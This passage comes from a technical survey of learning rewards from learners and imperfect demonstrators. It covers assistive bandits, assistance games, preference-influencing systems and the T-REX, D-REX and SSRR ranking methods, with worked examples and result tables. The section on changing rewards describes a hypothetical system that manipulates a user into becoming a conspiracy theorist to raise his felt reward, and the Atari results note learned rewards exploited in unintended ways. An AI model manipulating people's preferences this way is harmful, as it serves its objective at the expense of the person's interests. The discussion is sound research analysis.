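In practice the observer must estimate both the policies and the table from recorded runs. Ramponi and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with five kinds of region, using four learning algorithms. Their method recovered the reward weights for all four, including those that do not follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed for the gradient learner and needed more updates than Ramponi and colleagues' method for two of the others. Ramponi and colleagues' method also found a useful reward for both of two simulated robots, while Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one. The robot comparison was uneven, because Ramponi and colleagues gave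 their own method a few well-chosen features, such as the distance the robot moved, while Jacq and colleagues' method had to fit a neural network.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) drop the list of features and fit a neural network to the reward, but they assume more about the learner. She uses REINFORCE, a gradient method that makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, and the observer knows her learning rate. He can then work out the reward from the size and direction of each change in her policy.

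The learner may produce only one run before her policy changes again, which is too little data to estimate it. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore group several consecutive runs and treat them as if they came from one policy. A larger group provides more data but mixes policies that differ more, so the learning rate must be small. Their error bound reflects both effects, but it assumes that the policies in a group are independent, although each one is an update of the one before. The bound therefore supports the general trade-off better than it supports any exact group size.

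### When a learner is more informative than an expert

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) compares learners with demonstrators whose policy never changes. The observer in this paper knows more than the one in the casino because he sees what the person gets, though not how much she likes it.

In the paper's simplest example, a person chooses between two actions. One produces an apple and the other a banana, but with some probability the outcomes are swapped. The observer wants to know which fruit she prefers. If the probability of a swap is 50%, an experienced person knows her choice makes no difference, so she chooses at random and the observer learns nothing.

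A beginner does not know this. Suppose she tries the first action and gets an apple, which changes her estimate of that action from 0 to 1 if she prefers apples, or to −1 if she prefers bananas. Under noisy optimality with β = 1, she repeats the action 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. An observer who began with even odds and sees her repeat it now thinks there is a 73% chance that she prefers apples. Her choice is evidence of her taste even though her estimate of the action is mistaken.

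When swaps are rare, the experienced person is more informative because both of her choices reflect her preference, while the beginner's first choice is a guess. In a larger simulation on a 5-by-5 grid with slippery ground, the learner was more informative when the demonstrators' choices were noisy (β = 2), and the fixed demonstrator was more informative when their choices were more reliable (β = 10). In small randomly generated tasks, a single run by a learner typically revealed less than one by a fixed demonstrator, but the learner's whole series of runs revealed more. Giles and Chan explain that a fixed demonstrator repeatedly gives information about what the best behaviour is, whereas a learner reacts to many different outcomes, including bad ones.

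These gains depend on the observer knowing that she is learning. The grid task had 25 possible rewards, so he initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. When he wrongly treated a learner as fixed, that probability was barely higher after 181 runs. The early runs, before her behavior had settled, caused most of the error. Giles and Chan note that this supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record their demonstrations, though rehearsal also discards evidence that a better model could use.

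### The learning rule has to be roughly right

The observer does not always need to know every detail of the gambler's learning rule. Giles and Chan varied a parameter that controls how the learner credits earlier actions for later rewards. When the true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. Guo and colleagues point out that an observer who does not know the size of the gambler's bonuses can still work out that one machine's gap is twice another's, if he knows the form of her rule. However, all of these results come from simulated learners that used rules researchers had written down.

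Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to watching someone learn. The observer still has to assume that the gambler is trying to win and that she responds to her payouts in a particular way. She learns about the reward from the payouts, having not known it at the start, but the observer can infer it only by relying on the learning rule he has assumed.

People may follow rules that none of these methods include. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that people are known to randomise, but their estimators assume a gambler who does not. The newcomer might also eat at the worse café every Friday because her colleagues go there. After 1,000 working lunches, she would have eaten there about 200 times, and the upper-confidence estimator would put the gap between the cafés at about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, however bad the food was.

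## Helping a person who is still learning what they like

So far the observer has only watched the gambler. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Lawrence Chan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Siddhartha Srinivasa and Anca Dragan replaced him with a robot that can act on what it infers. The person plays the slot machines through the robot, and each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests a machine, based on which machines the robot has pulled so far and what they paid.
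2. The robot, which has seen her suggestions but none of the payouts, pulls that machine or a different one.
3. The person sees which machine the robot pulled and how much it paid.

The paper's motivating example is a robot that helps someone organise a desk while she is still trying out arrangements. If the robot takes into account that she is still learning what she likes, it can show her an arrangement she would never have tried, perhaps one better for her posture.

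The robot never has more information about the payoffs than she does, so the pair cannot do better than an ideal gambler. But the robot can still help an ordinary gambler by making her try machines she has neglected and by ignoring her stray suggestions.

### When help is possible

Helping is easy if the person already knows which machine is best and only makes random errors. The robot pulls whichever machine she has suggested most often. If she suggests the best machine with probability $f^*$ and machine i with probability $f_i$, Chan and colleagues show that the total expected regret, however long the game lasts, is at most

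$$\sum_{i} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i})^2},$$

where the sum covers every machine except the best one. With two machines whose average payoffs differ by 0.2, and a person who suggests the better one 80% of the time, the bound is 0.2/0.2 = 1. A person who has to learn the payoffs cannot do this well. On some sets of machines, any learner's regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and a robot that helps her faces the same limit.

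For a learner, Chan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee called consistency, which means that the average regret per round falls to zero. It holds as long as she suggests the machine with the highest average payout to date more often than any other. The robot explores in some rounds by pulling each machine in turn, and these rounds become rarer but never stop. In all other rounds, it pulls the machine she has suggested most often. The exploration makes her averages accurate, so in the long run most of her suggestions are for the best machine.

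### Why copying a learner fails

The robot has to explore. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck on a worse machine forever if the learner is greedy, suggesting whichever machine looks best to her at the time, and the robot always pulls the machine she has suggested most often. Their proof uses two machines, one of which she already knows.

Suppose the known machine pays 0.5 every round, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. At first she considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely for the unfamiliar machine. After s successes and f failures, her estimate of its average payoff is

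$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

This starts at 0.5 and stays at 0.5 or above as long as she has seen at least as many successes as failures. She tries the unfamiliar machine first and stays with it when the two are tied, so she gives up on it as soon as failures outnumber successes. If the robot follows her current suggestion, it then pulls only the known machine, so she learns nothing more about the other one and never goes back to it.

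Let x be the probability that failures ever get one ahead. The first play fails with probability 0.3, and then they are ahead at once. If it succeeds, failures have to catch up by one and then gain one more, and each of these has probability x. Therefore

$$x = 0.3 + 0.7x^2,$$

which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. The second is correct, because the machine succeeds more often than it fails and successes tend to pull away. So in about 43% of games she abandons the better machine, and the pair loses 0.2 a round from then on.

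A robot that counts all her suggestions is a little slower to switch machines than one that copies the latest. If she stops suggesting the good machine after a long run on it, the robot keeps pulling it for a while, and a few successes may lead her to suggest it again. But if the first play fails and the robot breaks ties in favour of her latest suggestion, it gets stuck on the known machine from the second round, so the probability of failure is still at least 0.3. After that she suggests the known machine every time, and a robot that assumes noisy optimality assigns a higher probability each round to her preferring it.

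Occasional exploration solves this with little loss. Suppose the robot pulls the unfamiliar machine in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. In 10,000 rounds that is 100 pulls, which are almost certain to show her that the machine pays more than 0.5. If it had paid only 0.3 on average, those pulls would have cost her 20 in total, or 0.002 a round.

### A bad gambler who is easy to help

A person who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" suggests the same machine again if it has just paid and otherwise suggests another at random. Without help, she never settles on one machine. If two machines pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, she leaves the better one after 30% of plays and the worse one after 50%. In the long run, she therefore spends three-eighths of her time on the worse machine and earns an average of 0.075 less per round than if she always played the better one.

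With a robot's help, she can do as well as the best possible gambler. After each pull, her next suggestion reveals whether the machine paid, because she suggests the same machine if it did and a different one if it did not. The robot can therefore reconstruct every payout and use the best strategy for an ordinary bandit, without needing to follow her suggestions. Chan and colleagues point out that it could do equally well with a person whose own strategy is very bad, such as always suggesting one particular machine after a payout and another after a failure.

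So what matters is how much her suggestions reveal about the payouts. Suppose that, in round t, the robot pulls a wrong machine with probability at most f(t). Then the information that her suggestions so far carry about which of the N machines is best, measured in bits, must be at least

$$(1 - f(t))\log_2 N - 1.$$

For four machines and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives 0.8 bits. For 1,024 machines it gives 8 bits. For only two machines it gives zero or less, so it sets no minimum. Her suggestions must also carry at least this much information about the payouts she has seen, since those are her only source. Guo and colleagues' limit for a passive observer depends on the same fact, but here the robot partly controls which payouts she sees, and she cannot tell it anything about a machine that it never pulls.

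### Fifty rounds with simulated people

To test the theory, Chan and colleagues simulated games with four machines and 50 rounds. Each machine paid 1 or 0, with a probability drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Besides win-stay, lose-shift, there were four simulated learners:

- an ε-greedy player, who suggests the machine with the best average 90% of the time and a random one otherwise
- a Thompson sampler
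- an "upper credible limit" player, who follows a noisy rule that researchers have used to model people in bandit tasks
- a Gittins index player, whose rule is optimal for an endless game in which later payouts count for less.

A sixth player knew the payoffs and made random errors.

The first experiment tested inference alone. An observer saw five choices and updated its beliefs about the payoffs, and the researchers recorded the logarithm of the probability density it then gave to the true payoffs. This score started at zero, so a negative number means that watching the choices misled the observer. For the second experiment, the researchers trained a neural network to act as the robot, using simulated games in which the training program could see the payoffs. The last two columns show how much total reward the robot added over 50 rounds.

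| Simulated person | Log-density, correct rule | Log-density, assuming noisy optimality | Reward added, correct rule | Reward added, assuming noisy optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 | 2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | 3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 | 2.43 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
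| Knows the payoffs | 1.55 | same | 1.46 | same |

For three of the five learners, an observer who assumed noisy optimality ended up with worse beliefs than he had before watching. A robot that made the same assumption left four of the five worse off than they were without help.

With the correct rule, the win-stay, lose-shift player's regret fell from about 7 to 3.5. The best unassisted player, who used the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2. In theory the two should be equal, and Chan and colleagues attribute the difference to imperfect training of the robot. They give the same explanation for why the robot made the Gittins player do slightly worse, when it could have left that player alone.

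They also measured how much information the first five suggestions carried about the best machine. Across twelve policies, this information had a correlation of −0.82 with the assisted pair's regret, so people whose suggestions were more informative were easier to help. Most of the twelve policies were variants of two rules, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, with different amounts of randomness. Within each family, the less random players were easier to help. When a person using Thompson sampling switches machines, the robot can't tell whether she has seen a bad payout or drawn an unusual random number.

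In another version of the game, the robot moves first and either pulls a machine itself or lets the person pull one. The trained robot began by pulling machines at random so that the person could see what they paid. Then it let her choose and watched, and it pulled the machine she seemed to favour for the remaining rounds. A robot trained to help someone who already knows the payoffs skipped the random pulls, since that person didn't need to see them.

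### A known rule and no real people

Like the observer in the inverse bandit, the robot relies on an assumption about how the person learns. Chan and colleagues tested this by pairing each robot with players it was not trained for. The robot trained for the ε-greedy player also helped three of the others, but no other robot helped the ε-greedy player. The robot trained for the Gittins player made every other player worse off except the upper-credible-limit player.

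The bandit also has no states, so a choice never affects which options come later. The people were all simulated, as they were in a follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021). The simulated person in the follow-up weighs losses more heavily than gains and overestimates small probabilities. The robot knows the exact form of this bias and sees what kind of reward each pull produces, but not how much the person values it.

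When the riskier machine was better, the person and robot together earned 84.12 on average over 300 rounds, against 81.98 for the person alone and 100.44 for an unbiased player. The improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the safer machine was better, the person's bias happened to suit the machines, but the robot still corrected it. The person earned 161.41 alone and 159.18 with the robot, a statistically significant loss.

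Researchers have built similar models of recommender systems. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), users learn an item's value to them by consuming it, and the system observes only whether they accept or reject each recommendation. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) studies a user who chooses between two items at a time and whose choices become accurate only with experience.

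### Games in which the person knows the goal

The assistive bandit belongs to a family of models called assistance games, in which a person and a machine work for a shared reward that the machine cannot observe. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Armstrong criticised. It assumes that the person knows the reward from the start. Recent work has made assistance games much larger and easier to solve but keeps this assumption.

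In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The assistant had to infer the right house, out of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities, from what the person did. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It learned well from corrections. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others. But the researchers had given each player a particular house to build. Someone designing a house as she goes might break a block just to see how the wall looks without it, and an assistant that took this as a correction would tear down a wall she might have kept.

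Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, rely even more on the person's knowledge. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two Tetris shapes, and two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The first shape needs the next block at the side. The second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The human wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 25%. She puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she acts as if she were alone considers this move certain under the first shape and 50% likely under the second, so its new probability is

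$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4.$$

The robot still rates the second shape as more likely and puts the next block on top, which completes the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have added one at the side and completed the same wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes instead that she chooses her moves to inform it. She would have put the block on top if she had wanted the second shape, so the robot concludes from one block at the side that she wants the first. With a person who is still deciding which shape she likes, the same reasoning would make the robot certain of a goal she does not have.

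In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game in which the person's preferences may change during play. She observes her current preference at the start of each round, and the assistant sees the resulting reward. The researchers give algorithms that bring the pair's long-run average reward to at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, provided the whole sequence of preferences is settled before play begins. They also prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can react to earlier rounds, as they would if the assistant's choices changed what she likes.

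### People who cannot yet say what they want

Studies with real people who are unsure of their preferences are rarer. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, a participant could state a preference, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. All 25 needed examples or an explanation at least once. They went on to state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation.

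These rates may be too high, because any written answer counted as a preference and some people may have made one up when asked again. The participants also didn't buy or wear any of the sweaters, so they formed opinions from information and never received anything like a payout.

The researchers then built a benchmark with simulated shoppers who start with only a few preferences. An assistant gets up to five turns of conversation, then recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. The right answer is an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. None of the five language models they tested scored above 56% in any product category. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, scored 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to help the shopper form them. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical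 features. GPT-4.1 mini's score rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of examples with full lists of features.

In this benchmark, a shopper's preferences exist before the conversation and never change once she has discovered them. *DiscoverLLM* (2026), a method for training assistants to help people work out what they want, also uses simulated users with a hidden structure of goals fixed in advance. Both therefore follow Plott's view that people discover their preferences. If a conversation led a shopper to want a different sweater that would have made her just as happy, the benchmark would record a failure.

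In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), real people designed signals for a small household robot. They browsed up to a hundred sounds, movements or videos at a time, tried them on the robot and stopped when they were satisfied. The researchers used this browsing as evidence of what people liked, so participants didn't have to answer a long series of rating questions. Participants then experienced the signals they had chosen while working with the robot on a task.

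### When exploration changes the preference

A robot that decides what a person tries may also shape what she ends up liking. The bandit model rules this out by assuming that each machine's average payoff is fixed, so pulling it changes only what she knows. But many tastes are acquired. Suppose two cafés are each worth 5 out of 10 to the newcomer at first, and every lunch at a café makes it worth 0.1 more to her. If the robot sends her to the first café ten times and the second five times, they are then worth 6 and 5.5. She will suggest the first, and the robot will conclude that it has found her favourite. If the numbers of visits had been reversed, it would have concluded that her favourite was the second. This is another case of constructed preferences, in which the robot's choices play the role of the professor's first question.

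In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) say that a system influences a person when her reward function develops differently than it would if the system did nothing. They let the reward function depend on her beliefs and emotions as well as her tastes, so a robot influences her both when it shows her that an abandoned machine pays well and when it gives her a taste for one café over another. They do not want to rule out all influence, since people use teaching and therapy in order to change.

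The difficulty is specifying which changes in a person's preferences a machine should aim for. In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first exposure, which has a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises his reward as he feels it at the time will therefore convert him if it has more than two rounds. A system that maximises his initial reward function will not, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when it starts, it will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be of much use.

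The most careful of the eight allows the system to act only if every reward function the person might come to have rates the outcome at least as highly as the outcome of doing nothing. This protects Bob, but it could also prevent the help the greedy gambler needs. After one failure, she estimates that the unfamiliar machine pays 1/3 on average, less than the 0.5 she can have for certain. Another pull is a mistake according to what she believes then, so the robot must let her keep taking the 0.5, and she loses 0.2 a round.

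The newcomer could give the robot permission in advance. She might agree to try an unfamiliar café every other Friday, although she expects most of those lunches to be worse than her usual one. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot represent such a wish directly, because its reward functions rate what the system does and have no separate term for how the person wants her own preferences to change. Her permission would justify the exploration, but someone would still have to choose the cafés, and if her tastes are acquired, that choice would partly determine which one she comes to prefer.

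## Ranked poor play in Atari games

The newcomer may not know which café she will end up preferring, but after two lunches she can often say which was better. A machine that learns from such comparisons can outperform every demonstration it was given. The best-known method is T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested on Atari games and simulated robots in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

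Standard IRL finds a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so a learner trained on poor play also plays poorly. T-REX instead finds a reward that fits a ranking of the demonstrations. Suppose three people play Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. They break 5, 10 and 15 bricks, and a judge ranks them in that order, from worst to best. A reward of 1 per brick fits the ranking, and the best play for that reward clears the whole wall, which none of the three came close to doing.

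### Fitting a reward to a ranking

T-REX starts from recordings of several runs, ordered from worst to best. It uses what appears on the screen and does not need the player's actions. A neural network gives each state s a reward r(s), and the return of a run is the sum of these rewards. For two runs i and j, the model's probability that j ranks higher is

$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{s \in j} r(s)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_{s \in i} r(s)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_{s \in j} r(s)\right)}.$$

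This is noisy optimality applied to a choice between two runs. If the predicted returns are 2 and 3, the second run has a 73% chance of ranking higher. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the judge's verdict. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the judge preferred the second run and 1.31 if the judge preferred the first. A reward of zero everywhere gives each run in a pair a 50% chance, so its loss is 0.69 on every pair. A reward that fits the ranking has a lower loss. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy for the learned reward.

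Twelve runs give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that has to learn from images. For all but one of the games, Brown and colleagues therefore cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from the runs and labelled each clip with the rank of its run. Some of these labels are wrong, since a good run can have bad stretches. They also chose the clips so that the one from the better run never started earlier in the game than the one from the worse run. This worked better than choosing clips at random, probably in part because it favours rewards that rise as the game progresses, a preference that came from the designers rather than the judge.

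### Beating the best demonstration

The researchers recorded the Atari demonstrations from a learning program at 12 stages of its training. They ranked the runs by their true scores and hid the score and the number of lives from the network. They then trained a new player on the learned reward for 50 million frames. In a second version, they replaced the true ranking with the majority votes of online workers who watched and compared pairs of runs.

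| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of workers' ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

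With the true ranking, the learner beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. Each result is the best of three training runs, which overstates the method's typical performance. The demonstrations were also very poor. A 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues started from demonstrations that scored 19,844 in Beam Rider and 101,120 in Seaquest, far above T-REX's scores in those games. But that method used 3,400 comparisons per game and beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games.

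T-REX scored nothing in Hero, a maze game with several objectives. In Pong, the learned reward relied on the wrong feature and favoured long games without a clear winner. The huge score in Q\*bert is weak evidence that T-REX learned the right reward, because the predicted returns matched the true scores poorly. The player scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration showed. Space Invaders gives better evidence, because the learned reward was highest for a screen with no aliens left, although no demonstration had reached that point.

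Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. The learner beat the best novice in three games, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 to the novice's 4,210. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which combine mazes with competing objectives.

The simulated robots had to run forward as far as possible. The table shows how far each one went when T-REX had the fewest and worst demonstrations and when it had the most.

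| Robot and number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, ranked by training time | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper, 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant, 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant, 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

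The one-legged Hopper came close to the best achievable distance after nine bad demonstrations. The four-legged Ant had 40 demonstrations but did much worse than the best of them, because its learned reward matched the true one less closely. In all of these tests, the researchers added a penalty for motor effort to the learned reward, so the ranking was not the only source of information about the reward.

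### Who can supply the ranking

T-REX can learn from a ranking that contains some errors. When Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring runs in the Hopper ranking, T-REX still worked with up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. With the workers' rankings, it still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight Atari games. It failed completely in Enduro, where the workers were least accurate, but did well in Beam Rider, where they were only slightly more accurate.

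Each pair of videos came with a short description of the game's goal, so these workers knew what to look for. T-REX assumes that whoever ranks the runs has "an internal goal or intrinsic reward". The driver who cannot weigh pedestrians against stop signs meets this requirement, since she can tell a good drive from a bad one. The newcomer can rank the lunches she has eaten but not lunches at cafés she has never tried. The man with the sofas may rank them differently each time the shop changes its display. Wu's annotators were about as accurate as the workers who ranked Enduro, if the dataset's existing labels are right.

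The fourth column of the robot table gives results for runs that nobody ranked. Brown and colleagues put them in the order in which the learning program had produced them and treated later runs as better. This worked about as well as the true ranking in most of the tests. But the program had improved because it received the true reward after every step, so the order of its runs reflected that reward. A person who learns from her own rewards could provide the same kind of evidence, but someone who practises without ever finding out how well she did could not. Occasional setbacks would do limited harm if most later runs were better.

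### Making a ranking by adding noise

In a second paper that year, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the judge. Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), makes its own ranking in four steps:

1. Train an imitator to copy the demonstrator's actions.
2. Let the imitator play with different amounts of noise, where a noise level of ε means that it takes a random action with probability ε.
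3. Rank the runs by noise, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX.

Events that become more common as noise increases get a low reward, and events that become rarer get a high one. This makes sense if the demonstrator plays better than random and noise makes the imitator worse. Suppose the imitator has many actions to choose from and, without noise, takes the best one 60% of the time. It then takes the best action about 30% of the time at a noise level of 0.5 and almost never at a noise level of 1. Brown and colleagues use this kind of count to prove that noise lowers performance. They treat all mistakes alike and assume that the imitator is equally reliable in every state. But in their experiments, performance did fall almost steadily as they added noise.

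D-REX learned from ten unranked demonstrations per Atari game. The last column of the table shows a player trained on a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
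| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every Atari game tested except Pong, and on two simulated robots. But an agent rewarded for staying alive also beat the best demonstration in three games, without using any demonstrations, so part of D-REX's gain in those games may reflect longer survival. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that D-REX learned more than survival, because a player can survive indefinitely in them by doing nothing.

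Brown and colleagues described D-REX as needing no side-information, but in the Atari games they added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. Without these, the learner sometimes stayed at the start screen, collecting a small reward for staying alive. They concede that this adds some domain knowledge. Ranking the recordings last gives the learner information about the reward, much like the signs that Syed and Schapire's designer supplied.

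### When the learner must win

The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the demonstrator. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with the same limit on the weights as in Abbeel and Ng's work. Let e be the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and let d be the largest difference in any feature expectation between the learned policy and the truly best one. The demonstrator's suboptimality gap is the best achievable return minus the demonstrator's return. The learner wins if

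$$\text{suboptimality gap} > d + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right side limits how far the learned policy's return can fall short of the best one. The difference in features contributes at most d. The error in the reward can shift each policy's return by at most e per step, or e/(1 − γ) in total, so comparing two policies adds at most 2e/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, e = 0.01 and d = 0.1, the right side is 0.3, so the learner beats any demonstrator who falls short of the best return by more than 0.3. With γ = 0.99, the limit rises to 2.1.

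Bad demonstrators are therefore easier to beat. A user cannot check the condition in advance, because e and d both depend on the true reward, and e covers every state, including states that no demonstration reached.

The paper also explains that rankings help because they show how the alternatives compare with each other, whereas a demonstration of the best option shows only that it beats them. Each correct comparison between randomly chosen runs eliminates about half of the remaining wrong weightings, so seven comparisons eliminate about 99%. Real comparisons are less informative because nobody can choose them this way. The next section describes a case in which ranking provably fails.

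D-REX's demonstrator does not need to know the reward, but her behaviour must be better than chance. Suppose the newcomer has eaten at the better café on 20 of 30 lunches. An imitator goes there 67% of the time without noise, 58% with a noise level of 0.5, and 50% when it chooses at random. The better café is most common in the top-ranked runs, so D-REX gives it the higher reward. If a few unlucky lunches had led her to prefer the other café by the same margin, D-REX would have given the higher reward to that one.

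Adding noise does not correct consistent mistakes either. Noisy copies of the driver who wrongly thinks a tunnel is closed use it more often than she does, so D-REX learns a reward that penalizes tunnels. The assumption that noise makes play worse also rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner, whose play would improve with noise.

### How quickly noise spoils play

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores the distances between them. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) showed that, with three runs, the loss is lowest when the middle run's return lies exactly halfway between the other two. D-REX therefore places the middle run halfway whether its noise level was 50% or 1%, although 1% noise may hardly affect play.

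Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained players in ten Atari and robot tasks. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve whose steepness and position depended on the task. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2% for D-REX's assumption. Their method, SSRR, first uses standard IRL to get a rough reward and an imitator. It scores noisy runs with the rough reward and fits an S-curve σ(η) to the scores, where η is the noise level. It then trains a new reward R to minimise the average over runs of

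$$\left(\sum_t R(s_t,a_t) - \sigma(\eta)\right)^2.$$

On three simulated robots, the resulting policies achieved 263%, 292% and 341% of the demonstrations' average return, compared with 149%, 139% and 189% for D-REX. For both methods, the researchers trained on the best of five learned rewards, which they picked by comparing them with the true reward, something a user who needs IRL would not have. In a physical test, people guided a robot arm through five weak topspin strokes in table tennis. The robot learned to return the ball 32% faster than in the demonstrations, counting only the 75% of its strokes that succeeded.

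SSRR depends on the rough reward to judge how much harm the noise does. If that reward misses something the demonstrator cares about, the S-curve will not restore it. In a follow-up, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) pointed out that random actions do little harm unless they fall at moments that matter, and that they produce only some kinds of bad play. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that in more complex tasks performance may not fall steadily as noise increases.

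### Learning from failures

Real failures can show a learner kinds of bad behaviour that noise would not produce. According to the 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Shiarlis and colleagues adapted maximum-entropy IRL in 2016 to learn from failures. Their method matches the average feature counts of the successful demonstrations and favours behaviour whose features differ from those of the failed ones. Someone has to sort the demonstrations into successes and failures, which amounts to a two-level ranking, and a designer has to choose the features.

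Feature counts summarise a whole run and do not show when it went wrong. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also uses when each state occurs in a run. It gives each state a label that starts at 0 and moves towards 1 by the end of a successful run, or towards −1 by the end of a failed one. If a robot pushes a block off a table, the last states before the fall get the lowest labels. Early states that occur in both kinds of run get labels near zero. A network then learns to predict the labels, and its prediction is the reward.

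The method requires runs labeled as successes or failures. For tasks without a clear success or failure, Li and colleagues divide the runs at a threshold on their true return, but calculating that return requires the reward that IRL is supposed to find.

### Later frames as better frames

T-REX's way of fitting a reward is still in use. *TROFI* (2025), for example, applies it to fixed datasets in which only some runs are ranked. Robotics researchers have also extended ranking by time from whole runs to the frames within a run. In *Rank2Reward*, Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) use the same logistic loss as T-REX to train a network on videos of a task so that later frames score higher than earlier ones. Nobody has to rank the frames because their order in the video is already known.

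The drawback is a stronger assumption about the demonstrator. Yang and colleagues assume that the videos show optimal behaviour and that it makes steady progress towards the goal. Their method builds on T-REX, which was designed for poor play, but it needs expert demonstrations.

People who operate robots remotely often fumble and try again. Suppose a 100-frame video shows an operator stacking blocks. The operator is holding a block at frame 30, drops it at frame 40 and then picks it up again. A model that measures progress by time rates frame 30 at 0.3 and frame 40 at 0.4, so it counts dropping the block as progress.

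*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent reward models on such recordings. The models scored 0.09, 0.30 and 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1, for rating the moments before a mistake above the moment of the retry. The model that was best at ordering the frames of clean runs scored lowest.

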